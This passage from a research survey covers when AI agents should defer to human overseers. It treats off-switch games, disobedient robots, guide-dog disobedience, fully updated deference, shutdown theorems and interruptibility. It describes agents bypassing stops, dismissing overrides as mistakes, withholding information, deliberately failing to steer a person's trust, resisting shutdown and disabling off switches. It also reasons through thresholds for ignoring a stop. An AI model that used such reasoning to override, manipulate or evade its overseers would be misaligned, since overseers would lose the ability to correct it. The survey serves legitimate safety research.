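If the agent always waits, the overseer has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she lets it run. The average payoff is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, legacy code brings +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code brings 0 on version 1.0, where she stops it, and +5 on version 2.0, where she lets it run. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best joint plan, and it has the agent bypass her half the time even though both want the same thing and she makes no errors of reasoning.

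The explanation is that she would stop legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. If an agent with legacy code did wait and she stopped it, the agent should conclude that the code would have worked. She would have stopped it to guard against modern code, which she couldn't rule out.

Giving the overseer more information can make the agent defer less. One variant has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

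| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can read only the first digit of the version, she stops everything on version 1. The agent then does best by waiting for her decision with both types, for an average payoff of 1. If she can read the whole number, she stops the code on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1, which is right for type B and wrong for type A. Waiting every time would now give an average payoff of 7/6, but the agent can get 4/3 by running type A without asking and waiting only with type B, for which her better information has made her answers more useful.

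Telling the overseer everything the agent observes restores deference. If the agent in the first example reports which type of code it has, she can choose correctly in all four cases and the average payoff rises to 2. The paper proves that whenever the agent can pass on its whole observation, some optimal plan has it always defer. A channel that carries only part of the observation can make it defer less. The paper also considers an overseer who infers nothing from the agent's choice to wait. Giving her more information can lower the average payoff, which gives the agent a reason to withhold information.

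These games last one round and the agent loses nothing by asking. The paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. Like the toddler example, they concern whether the agent should offer the overseer a decision, not whether it should obey her order to stop.

An uncertain overseer's approval can be as uninformative as her decision to stop the agent. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. The supervisor can't read the sensors and puts the risk of a hazard at 30%. Fetching the item is worth +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if it isn't, so she would stop the robot only if she put the risk above 430/1270, or about 34%. At 30%, she would let it proceed even if it asked her. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the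 robot goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls.

Both would do better if she knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She could then infer from its question that the rack is unsafe, and she would stop it whatever her initial estimate was. She couldn't infer this from the question of an agent that asks before every action. Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game*, in which the human also chooses whether to trust or to oversee. The original off-switch game is the special case in which she always oversees.

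### Showing, undoing and asking

An agent that suspects its overseer was unsure should leave the folder alone, then change either what the overseer knows or what she stands to lose. Showing her a list of the files, with the location of every second copy, lowers her estimate of the risk. If she would lose 190 from a mistake, that estimate has to fall from 20% to below 5% before she agrees. If the agent's check for duplicates reports that the folder is safe, and she knows the check is right 95% of the time for both safe and unsafe folders, she should lower her estimate to about 1%.

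The evidence will persuade her only if she trusts it. If she believes the check is right just 60% of the time, the same report lowers her estimate to 14%, and she still says no. She would need four independent checks with the same result to go below 5%. Çelikok and colleagues describe a simulated rover that can judge the quality of rocks from a distance, working with a human who thinks its sensor is poor. The rover could repeat its measurements until the human is convinced, but this may take longer than driving to every rock. The agent with the folder may persuade its overseer more by opening two or three of the duplicates in front of her than by giving her another automated report.

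Making the action reversible lowers L, the loss from a mistake. If the agent moves the folder to a recycle bin and L falls to 5, for the time she would spend restoring it, her threshold rises from 5% to 67%, and she can accept the move without learning anything new about the files. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by what could be restored or compensated for afterwards. Its default is to ask a person before any action in the three least reversible classes. It warns that an action can do serious harm even if compensation is possible later. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that restoring a file does not take back a software release that contained it, and recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as its command. A recycle bin that empties after 30 days offers little protection to someone who opens her accounts once a year.

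The agent can also ask the overseer why she stopped it: "Did you see something in this folder that you need, or could you not tell what was in it?" She can answer in a few seconds, and her answer distinguishes between the two explanations. If the agent asks only "May I delete this folder?", she faces the same decision she faced when she pressed stop.

### A convenient excuse

The obvious objection is that a mistaken agent would also conclude "she just didn't understand." An agent can explain almost any override this way. The more confident it is, the more plausible the explanation will seem to it, since a confident agent will usually think it knows more than the person who stopped it.

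Çelikok and colleagues ran their simulated experiment twice. In the first run, the machine was right about the moves and the human was wrong; in the second, their beliefs were swapped. Both times, the human overrode the machine because her beliefs differed from its own, and the machine learned to predict what she would allow. The overrides revealed her beliefs but not whose beliefs were true, which the experimenters knew because they had built the simulated world.

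But the overseer's ignorance excuses the agent only if the agent knew something relevant that she didn't, and then it should be able to show her. At a risk of 20% and a loss of 20, an overseer who merely lacked information would have let the deletion go ahead. If she stopped it, she either put the risk above one third or expected a mistake to cause a loss of more than 40. In the first case, she may have had a reason for her higher estimate, and the agent should find out what it was. In the second, an agent with no better information than hers was wrong to propose the deletion.

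The agent also has to consider that she may have looked. Suppose that, for the folders where a mistake costs 190, she opens half before deciding and judges those perfectly. Of 200 deletions, she stops all 100 that she hasn't inspected and the 20 bad ones among the rest. She hadn't looked in 83% of the cases she stopped, and 67% of the stopped deletions were good. After a stop, the agent should therefore lower its estimate that the deletion was good from 80% to 67%, whereas it would stay at 80% if it were sure she hadn't looked.

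Several observations can tell the two explanations apart.

| Observation | She couldn't tell | She saw something wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | She hadn't opened the folder | She had opened it |
| Pattern of her stops | More of them where a mistake would cost more | More of them where the folders really are bad |
| After she sees the agent's evidence | She usually agrees | She still refuses |
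| Stopped deletions, checked later | About as many were good as among all deletions | Most were bad |

Her response to evidence is the quickest of these to obtain. Suppose that someone who merely lacked information agrees nine times in ten once she has seen the file list, and someone with a real objection agrees one time in ten. If she refuses again, the chance that she didn't know falls from 83% to 36%. If she is shown new evidence and still refuses, it falls to about 6%, and the agent has little basis for blaming her ignorance. Whether she accepts a reversible version is a weaker test, because people who can't tell what is in a folder will often agree to archive it, and so will people who know that it holds their accounts.

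Later outcomes are the strongest evidence and the hardest to get, since a stopped action normally has no outcome. The agent could archive the folders she saved and note which ones she opens over the next year. If she couldn't tell good deletions from bad, about 80% of those folders should be disposable, compared with about 18% for the discerning overseer. With software, it is sometimes possible to run the alternative and see its outcome. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays agents' runs in a simulated office to test AI supervisors, which may step in once before an action that can't be undone. A supervisor loses credit both for breaking a run that was going to succeed and for letting an agent make a mistake.

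An agent running these tests can steer the answer through its choice of evidence, so its part in them needs watching. Chen and colleagues computed the best plan for a robot that would drop the glass nine times in ten and was allowed to fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to see whether the person trusted it. If she did, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. The plan served her interests as the researchers had scored them, but it worked by managing her beliefs. An agent that wants to know whether its overseer objects to a deletion must also show her the files that count against it, including the one spreadsheet for which it found no second copy.

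## Mistaken overseers and mistaken models of overseers

An overseer can have all the information she needs and still press stop by mistake, perhaps because she misread a folder's name or hit the wrong key. If the agent concludes that the override was an error, it keeps its plan and learns nothing about her wishes, so a wrong conclusion can easily go uncorrected. But an agent that recognised real errors could serve its overseer better than one that obeys every order.

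### What a disobedient robot can gain

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders. At each step a person orders one of several actions, and the robot chooses which one to take. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much she values each feature of an action, such as the disk space it frees or the records it destroys. The value of an action a to her is θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists its features and θ her weights. She is noisily rational, so she sometimes orders an action that isn't the best one. The robot estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate.

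The autonomy advantage is the average extra value that the robot obtains compared with following the order:

$$A=\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\cdot\phi(a_{\text{robot}})-\theta\cdot\phi(a_{\text{order}})\big]$$

When the robot obeys, the two actions are the same and the difference is zero, so the robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

Suppose an agent has a long list of old installer folders to consider deleting. Deleting them is either good in every case (+10) or bad in every case (−20), and the agent again starts out 80% sure that it is good. The overseer has β = 10, so she stops 27% of good deletions and 88% of bad ones, and her mistakes are independent of each other. If she stops the first deletion, its expected utility is −3.5, and the agent should obey. But if she allows the first and stops the second, the agent is still 88% sure that the deletions are good, and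 the second deletion's expected utility is +6.5, so the robot in this model would disobey her. Once it knows which case it is in, it can ignore her mistakes and average 8 per folder, compared with 5.4 for an obedient agent, which gives it an autonomy advantage of 2.6.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one. The best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational. They also prove that any robot whose estimate converges on the person's true preferences eventually gains the largest possible advantage over an obedient robot. At that point, it follows the person's orders only when they are optimal.

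Their simulations gave the robot 10 actions and 10 features, set β to 2, and drew the person's preferences at random. As before, the robot's advantage grew as it learned, and its obedience fell. With a more error-prone person, it learned more slowly but eventually gained more, because there were more mistakes to avoid. The simulations treat each step as independent of the next, so no single act of disobedience can ruin the rest of the task.

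The simulated robot used maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the preferences that would have made the person's orders most probable. This method ignores the robot's prior beliefs, but it has two useful properties. The robot obeys the first order whenever any preferences would make that order the best one. It also acts the same way if it misjudges how noisy her orders are, because assuming twice the noise only doubles the estimated preference weights and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The same mistake can change what the theoretically optimal robot does, because the noise it assumes determines how far her orders can outweigh its prior beliefs.

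### What the robot leaves out

All these gains require the robot's list of features to include everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the list, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a blindly obedient robot, an outcome they call "rebellion regret". When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but it eventually reached the full advantage over a blindly obedient robot.

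For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 installer folders contain licence keys that the overseer needs. The agent has no concept of a licence key, so all 100 look alike to it. This overseer never makes a mistake, so she stops exactly those 20 deletions. The agent still assumes that β = 10, so it would expect about 27 stops even if every deletion were good. Because it sees only 20, it becomes almost certain that all the deletions are good and dismisses the 20 correct stops as mistakes. Obeying her would be worth 8 per folder, but deleting everything is worth only 4, so the autonomy advantage is −4.

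An agent that also recorded file types might have noticed that she always stopped it at folders with a certain kind of file. With more features, an agent has more ways to explain an order before dismissing it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

### A test of the robot's model

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot first obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order had been its first. A maximum-likelihood robot with a sound model should nearly always have obeyed. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots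 with missing features and did not harm those with complete lists.

The test works because a short list of features can explain few orders. Suppose the overseer tells the agent which of ten folders to delete, and the agent knows only their sizes. Whatever weight the agent puts on size, the best folder to delete is either the largest or the smallest. If the overseer's reasons have nothing to do with size, the agent can explain only about two orders in ten. But with ten features and ten randomly drawn actions, as in the simulations, each action is the best under some set of weights.

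The test is useless if the overseer can only allow or stop a deletion. The agent that doesn't know about licence keys would pass every time, because it can explain any single decision with one feature, by supposing either that she wants folders like this deleted or that she wants them kept.

Carey describes another failure, in which the robot can't tell two actions apart. The person repeatedly orders the better action, but the robot records both as the same action. Its predictions of her orders look perfect, so it passes the test and then performs the worse action indefinitely. For instance, an agent that records both archiving and deleting as "clearing away" might watch its overseer archive ten folders and then delete the eleventh. If the better action is shutting down, the robot may ignore shutdown orders permanently.

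### Corrections that no known preference explains

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot evaluates each correction separately. In one task, a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright. The robot's model includes the cup's distance from the table but not its angle. An ordinary learning method therefore treats the push as a correction to that distance and changes the arm's height, which the person then has to correct as well.

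Their method considers how efficient the push was. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm happens to drop, she probably had another purpose. The robot calculates its confidence that it understands the push as

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

where u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight that people give to saving effort. From earlier trials in which people had known aims, the robot learns how confidence relates to the probability that its model can explain a correction. It then scales down what it learns from the push accordingly. If it is certain that it can't explain the push, it learns nothing.

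Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm. The method did as well as the ordinary one when they corrected something in the robot's model. When they corrected something outside the model, the robot ended up closer to the behaviour they were asked to teach, and they reported less unwanted learning. They did not rate the robot significantly better at the task or at understanding them, perhaps because it still had no way to learn what they wanted.

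The robot can also be confidently wrong if something in its model correlates with what the person wants. In another test, people moved the cup to keep it away from their bodies, but the robot's model did not include distance from the body. From one starting position, some of these movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot concluded that people cared about the laptop. Likewise, if the folders with licence keys are also the largest, the agent may conclude that its overseer wants to keep large folders.

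Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction could stop and ask or, in some assistive tasks, discard the correction and carry on. Carrying on after a stop would be dangerous for an agent that deletes files. Milli and colleagues' robot responds to similar evidence by becoming more obedient. An agent can draw on both approaches by obeying the stop without changing its estimate of the overseer's preferences until it learns more. Freedman and colleagues also recommend falling back on a safe policy when a person does something that the robot's model rules out.

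Adding more features doesn't solve the whole problem. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a richer model can more easily explain each correction, so it may mistake a preference missing from its model for slight noise. It may need many more corrections before it finds that no single explanation fits them all.

### How much a wrong model of people matters

Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong in practice. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a tiny error in the model can in theory lead to a huge mistake about what someone wants. But their proof requires the person's biases to appear at exactly the actions that the robot happened to observe. Under a milder assumption, they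 prove that the average squared error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the assumption is that if someone becomes less likely to choose an action as she values something more, she won't start becoming more likely to choose it as that value rises further. In their experiments, which included data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred preferences.

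The type of error can matter more than its size. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong type of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person might head for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes she just makes random mistakes concludes that she values the small reward almost as much as the larger one. Similarly, an overseer might stop a clean-up because she is thinking only about this afternoon's work, and the agent might conclude that she doesn't care about disk space.

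### When the agent's own values are wrong

The agent may be the one that is mistaken. Carey describes an agent that ignored shutdown orders because of a flipped sign in its reward function. A hard-coded shutdown helped only if the agent couldn't avoid the button, so Carey tried several ways to remove the agent's reason for avoiding it.

| Shutdown design | What the faulty agent does | Best average payoff for the person |
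|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, but avoidable | Avoids the button | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working agent | Zero |
| Compensation for shutting down, where avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down when told to | Positive |
| Compensation for shutting down, where avoiding the button pays a little | Avoids the button | Negative |

In the last two rows, an agent that reaches the button gets as much for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. It has no reason to resist at that point, but any small benefit from another route is enough to make it avoid the button altogether. Carey suggests, for example, that it might find another use for the button's hardware.

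A shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so Carey argues that it shouldn't depend on the agent having the right beliefs about people. He calls for a small, separately verified module that can halt the agent, and an agent that has no incentive to remove the module and some incentive to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general negative result for agents that simply maximise expected reward. The result covers cases where the reward function gives catastrophes a positive score and shutdown a score of zero.

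### Why behaviour can't show that she was wrong

More data would not settle whether the overseer or the agent was mistaken. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer that already knows what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases. Her behaviour reveals only the combined result, p(R). They prove that for any R, some planner would produce exactly the same behaviour.

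Suppose an overseer always stops the agent from deleting her accounts but lets it delete everything else. At least three explanations fit all her decisions equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To keep her accounts and clear the rest | She picks the better option |
| To lose her accounts and keep the rest | She always picks the worse option |
| Nothing in particular | She follows fixed habits |

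Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third is probably simpler than the truth, because a realistic description of a person has to include how strongly each of her biases affects her. The argument about the third explanation is informal, and all these comparisons assume a reasonable choice of programming language. Without other information, any policy the observer adopts could incur at least half the largest possible loss.

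People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions about what humans want and how they go wrong, and call these normative assumptions. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. An agent that relies on it assumes from the start that some stops are mistakes, rather than discovering this from evidence, which is how the agent in the licence-key example could misread a perfect overseer.

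The overseer's words are also behaviour, so the agent needs an assumption to interpret them too. But it is much safer to assume that someone who says "sorry, wrong button" means it than to assume that someone who disagrees with the agent has made a mistake. So a designer could let the agent treat an override as an error only when the overseer retracts it.

In principle, it would also help an agent to know how its overseer reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his manner that his hand is better. She calls either way, but her reasoning differs. An agent usually can't inspect its overseer's reasoning.

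They also draw a more troubling conclusion from Milli and colleagues' argument. If a robot serves an irrational person better by disobeying her, it might serve her better still by taking control away from her. In their model, the robot can gain by changing how she behaves, and her interest in making her own decisions cannot be represented.

### The guide dog at the kerb

Guide dogs are a well-known example of disobedience that people want. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses them to argue that AI systems should sometimes override an instruction to prevent harm. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the handler at a street crossing listens to the traffic and gives the command "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing, while the dog watches for cars that might enter the crosswalk and refuses to go if it isn't safe.

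Handlers deliberately maintain this behaviour. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a lecture from a guide-dog school, recommends a regular exercise at a quiet side road. The handler waits for a car to approach, says "forward" just before it pulls in front of the dog, and praises the dog if it stays put. A handler who habitually rushes the dog into the street can undo the training, because the dog learns that she wants an instant response.

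*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this partnership mathematically. A leader proposes an action, and a follower either carries it out or refuses, in which case nothing changes. Only the follower can tell which actions would harm the leader. If a safe route to the goal exists and both play optimally, they reach the goal, even though the follower gets no reward for doing so. In this model, the leader benefits from having a follower that can refuse.

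Refusal can also go too far in this model. The follower gets a reward each time it blocks a harmful action, so it has an incentive to steer the pair into what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where the goal is out of reach and the follower can keep refusing harmful proposals forever. Dogs have a milder version of this problem. Pilot Dogs warns that a dog that is too aware of traffic may begin to "stick" at kerbs, and advises handlers to suspend the exercise for a few days.

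The main objection to extending this permission to AI agents is that the model assumes the follower knows what is harmful. Pilot Dogs says that a correct response "can never be guaranteed", and Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes. A guide dog's mistaken refusal usually does little harm, because the pair just waits at the kerb and the handler still makes the decision. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* tells the handler to take a moment to reassess the traffic before repeating the command. *R-HTN* (2026), a paper on planning programs that can refuse commands, describes the principle as "pause and assess".

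An agent that keeps deleting files after its user tells it to stop does the opposite of what a guide dog does, because it takes the risky action and leaves her no time to reconsider. The guide dog is a better precedent for an agent that refuses to delete a folder because it has found the only copy of her accounts inside.

Obeying a mistaken stop also does less harm than carrying out a mistaken deletion, because the folder will still be there tomorrow. Suppose the delay lowers the payoff by 1 and the overseer will give the right answer when the agent asks again. The agent should then ignore the stop only if, after taking the stop into account, it is more than 95% sure that the deletion is good. Even that threshold would not have protected the licence keys, because the agent's faulty model made it almost certain that the deletion was good.

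But stopping is not always the safe option. Guide Dogs for the Blind advises handlers who are more than a couple of strides into a street to keep going, because a driver may expect them to. Similarly, an agent moving the accounts to another disk might need to finish copying a file before it stops, to avoid leaving a damaged copy. It can do this without deleting the original or starting on the next file.

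Mirsky would eventually allow much more than this. In one of her examples, a warehouse robot breaks through a fence to move explosives away from a fire. She also sets limits, including clear boundaries on what an agent may do alone and ultimate control by its human designers. She warns that people could exploit an agent's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards. She proposes that researchers start by assuming that the agent and the people it works with have exactly the same objectives. Carey's agent with the flipped sign would wrongly believe that it met this condition.

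## Whether an override should count as evidence at all

Carey's agent with the flipped sign and the agent that knew nothing of licence keys both reasoned sensibly from a faulty starting point and became confident that they should carry on. If an agent stops only when being told to stop changes its mind, its overseer can't rely on the off switch when she needs it most. Some researchers therefore want agents to comply whatever they believe. The agent would leave the folder alone because its overseer told it to stop, regardless of its opinion of the folder. The strictest designs also don't let the agent learn from overrides.

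### When the agent has learned enough

In the off-switch game, an agent waits for the overseer because her answer is informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this reason holds only while the agent has something to learn from her, a problem known as fully updated deference. Waiting for a rational overseer raises the expected utility of the folder decision from 4 to 8. But if the agent can find out in some other way whether she needs the folder, it gets the 8 without waiting for her.

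*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an agent that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent starts making blue paperclips, but its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so it drops the blue theory. It could now guess between the other two, with a 50% chance of being right, or make half of each. If it lets the programmer switch it off instead, people will pursue what they want by themselves. Shutdown is the best of these options if people would achieve more than half of what the agent could with full knowledge. With a hundred theories left instead of two, they would only need to achieve more than 1%, so an agent with many theories seems to have a strong reason to accept shutdown.

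But the agent has a better option: resist shutdown, find out which theory is right and then act on it. It can foresee this while it is still uncertain, so it has a reason to resist from the start. People eventually get what they want if one of its theories is true, but if all of them are false, the agent learns everything it can and still does the wrong thing, and nobody can stop it. The article's example is an agent that asks people for their favourite colour and then turns the universe into paperclips of that colour.

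Making people's wishes harder to learn wouldn't solve the problem. A stop gives the agent a reason to defer only if what people do is evidence of what they want. But if it is, the agent can also learn what they want by watching them, without letting them switch it off.

### Whether the doubt runs out

Stuart Russell replied that an agent with suitably open-minded initial beliefs would approach the truth gradually. As long as it could learn more, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He also questioned whether an agent should resist shutdown in order to learn. Continuing to observe is an action, and people might object to it, for instance if the agent is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the agent should let them decide whether it continues.

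Yudkowsky answered that the agent can stop investigating before it is certain. It stops once it expects further evidence to add less value than gathering it would lose, and then acts on its average estimate. The folder example supports him. With a rational overseer, the value of waiting is 20 times the probability that the deletion is bad. If asking her lowers the payoff by 1, the agent stops asking once that probability falls below 5%.

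The overseer might still stop the agent unasked. If she were rational and the agent knew it, her stop would change its mind however small its doubt was. But a stop by the β = 10 overseer makes deletion look worse than leaving the folder alone only if the agent was less than about 87% sure beforehand. An agent that was 95% sure would still expect +5.6 from deleting the folder after she stopped it. So the agent's uncertainty may never disappear, as Russell says, but it can still become too small to make the agent obey.

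If the agent's remaining confidence is justified, this does little harm. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the dispute depends on whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. Russell thinks this would happen only if the agent's initial beliefs ruled out nearly everything people might care about. He adds that if the initial beliefs exclude the truth but include something only 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit. Yudkowsky believes every learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values.

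The licence-key agent shows that the failure doesn't require absurd initial beliefs. Its model was missing only one feature, yet it produced half the value that obedience would have. A small omission from an agent's model can therefore be a large error in Russell's sense. But the example doesn't show that all learning rules fail this way.

### Why an ordinary agent cares about the button

Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) assumes nothing about how the agent learns. The problem, taken from Nate Soares and colleagues, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

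The First Theorem is that an agent that prefers continuing to shutdown will try to prevent its overseer from pressing the shutdown button, and one that prefers shutdown will try to cause the press. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the overseer will press the button if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If continuing is worth 4 to the agent and shutdown 0, leaving the button alone has an expected value of 2, lowering the chance 3.6 and raising it 0.4, so the agent lowers it. The proof assumes that the agent has stable, consistent preferences, prefers better chances of better outcomes, thinks one step ahead and doesn't care about tampering with the button as such.

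Thornley's Second Theorem shows that an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes can rarely lack a preference about shutdown. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts when the lives are the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, adding one fact to either side creates a preference. So of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one, it can be indifferent in at most six.

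According to the Third Theorem, the effort of tampering with the button won't always deter an agent that is even slightly patient. In some cases, the agent will accept a loss now to affect the button later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss. For example, an agent that values facts equally whenever it finds them might give up finding one today to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from finding three tomorrow. This is awkward because agents need patience to be useful.

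Thorstad objects that these preferences describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes might prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. It would then be averse to tampering with the button after a request, which violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Thornley doubts that developers could train such an aversion to be general and strong enough, because what counts as tampering is complicated. Thorstad's reply shows that the theorems don't make resistance inevitable. But his solution requires the agent to have roughly the right values, and a design that works whatever the agent believes is meant to avoid that requirement.

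### Taking away the stake in shutdown

One such design is utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues examined and Armstrong developed. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes the basic aim as giving the agent one goal until someone presses the button and another afterwards. The designer adds a correction to the agent's utility to keep it from favouring either state. In the example above, the agent would receive 4 for shutting down, the same as it expects from continuing, so preventing the press, causing it and leaving the button alone would all be worth 4.

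The correction matches whatever the agent expects, so it works equally well for an agent with absurd expectations. But an agent that doesn't care whether the button works won't maintain it. If the button breaks and repairing it lowers the outcome's value by 0.1, repairing it is worth 3.9 and leaving it broken is worth 4. The agent will therefore leave it broken, although Soares and colleagues had wanted agents to repair their safety measures.

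In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between lives of the same length. It would choose at random between lives of different lengths, which is how Thornley defines having no preference. No improvement to either life, however large, would change that.

A capable agent always thinks that early and late shutdown are both possible, so it chooses between plans that can each end either way. It therefore need not resist shutdown at random. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

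| Plan | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting gives it more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent instead compares the plans separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips at both lengths, so it allows shutdown, even though nobody wants it to have the goal of making paperclips.

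The result holds only if resisting uses up some of the agent's resources, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. He discusses two exceptions. The agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the button, which he would guard against by providing several ways to shut it down. It might also take successful resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect ten paperclips instead of two if it resists and survives. Neither plan is then better for both lengths. Thornley argues that surviving after very little effort would be stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In his example, this lowers its chance of early shutdown by only 0.01 percentage points.

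Such an agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. In an extension of the proposal, the agent adds up the results for each length of time it might run, without weighting them by probability. Investing totals $3 ($0 if it is shut down early, $3 if it isn't) and taking the money totals $2 ($1 either way), so it invests. But it would still invest if there were a 99% chance of shutdown before the payoff, when investing would earn an average of three cents.

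Thorstad criticises the proposal because people are often better off when the agent serving them runs for longer. He describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way to collect coins in a grid. The agents did almost as well as possible for each length of game, but they chose between short and long games at random, and would do so even if the long game offered vastly more coins. Thorstad compares them to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar objection by pointing out that this is a mistake only for someone who prefers freedom to jail, and his agent has no corresponding preference about how long it runs. The agent's choices are therefore consistent, but its user may still end up with fewer coins.

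The proposal also has a more basic limitation for most overrides. If the overseer stops one deletion and leaves the agent running, she hasn't shortened the agent's life. Nothing in the proposal then prevents the agent from preferring that she had allowed the deletion, or from avoiding her next override.

### Which learning rules notice an override

Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility covers interruptions after which the agent resumes its work. Under this approach, interruptions shouldn't affect what the agent learns to do, so it should learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted. Some common learning rules already work this way. Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, including damage to a robot.

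Their model extends the standard description of reinforcement learning with one function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a actually happens in situation s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, this is the probability that the policy chooses a. If the overseer always replaces deletion with archiving, the probability of deletion is zero whatever the policy chooses.

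Langlois and Everitt compare four learning rules. Three of them estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of the next step, but they differ in which next step they count:

- Q-learning counts the best available next action, whether or not the overseer would let it happen.
- Virtual Sarsa counts the action that the agent's own policy would choose next.
- Empirical Sarsa counts the action that actually happens next, including any override.
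- Evolution strategies ignore individual steps, try out many policies and favour those with the highest total reward.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for each deletion, but its overseer stops it every time it opens a certain folder and tries to delete that folder. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value opening the folder at 10, because the agent would delete it next if the overseer didn't intervene, while empirical Sarsa values opening it at 0, because the overseer always prevents the deletion. An agent that uses empirical Sarsa will therefore look for folders that the overseer isn't watching.

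Langlois and Everitt tested the rules in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from reaching its goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

| Learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
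| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
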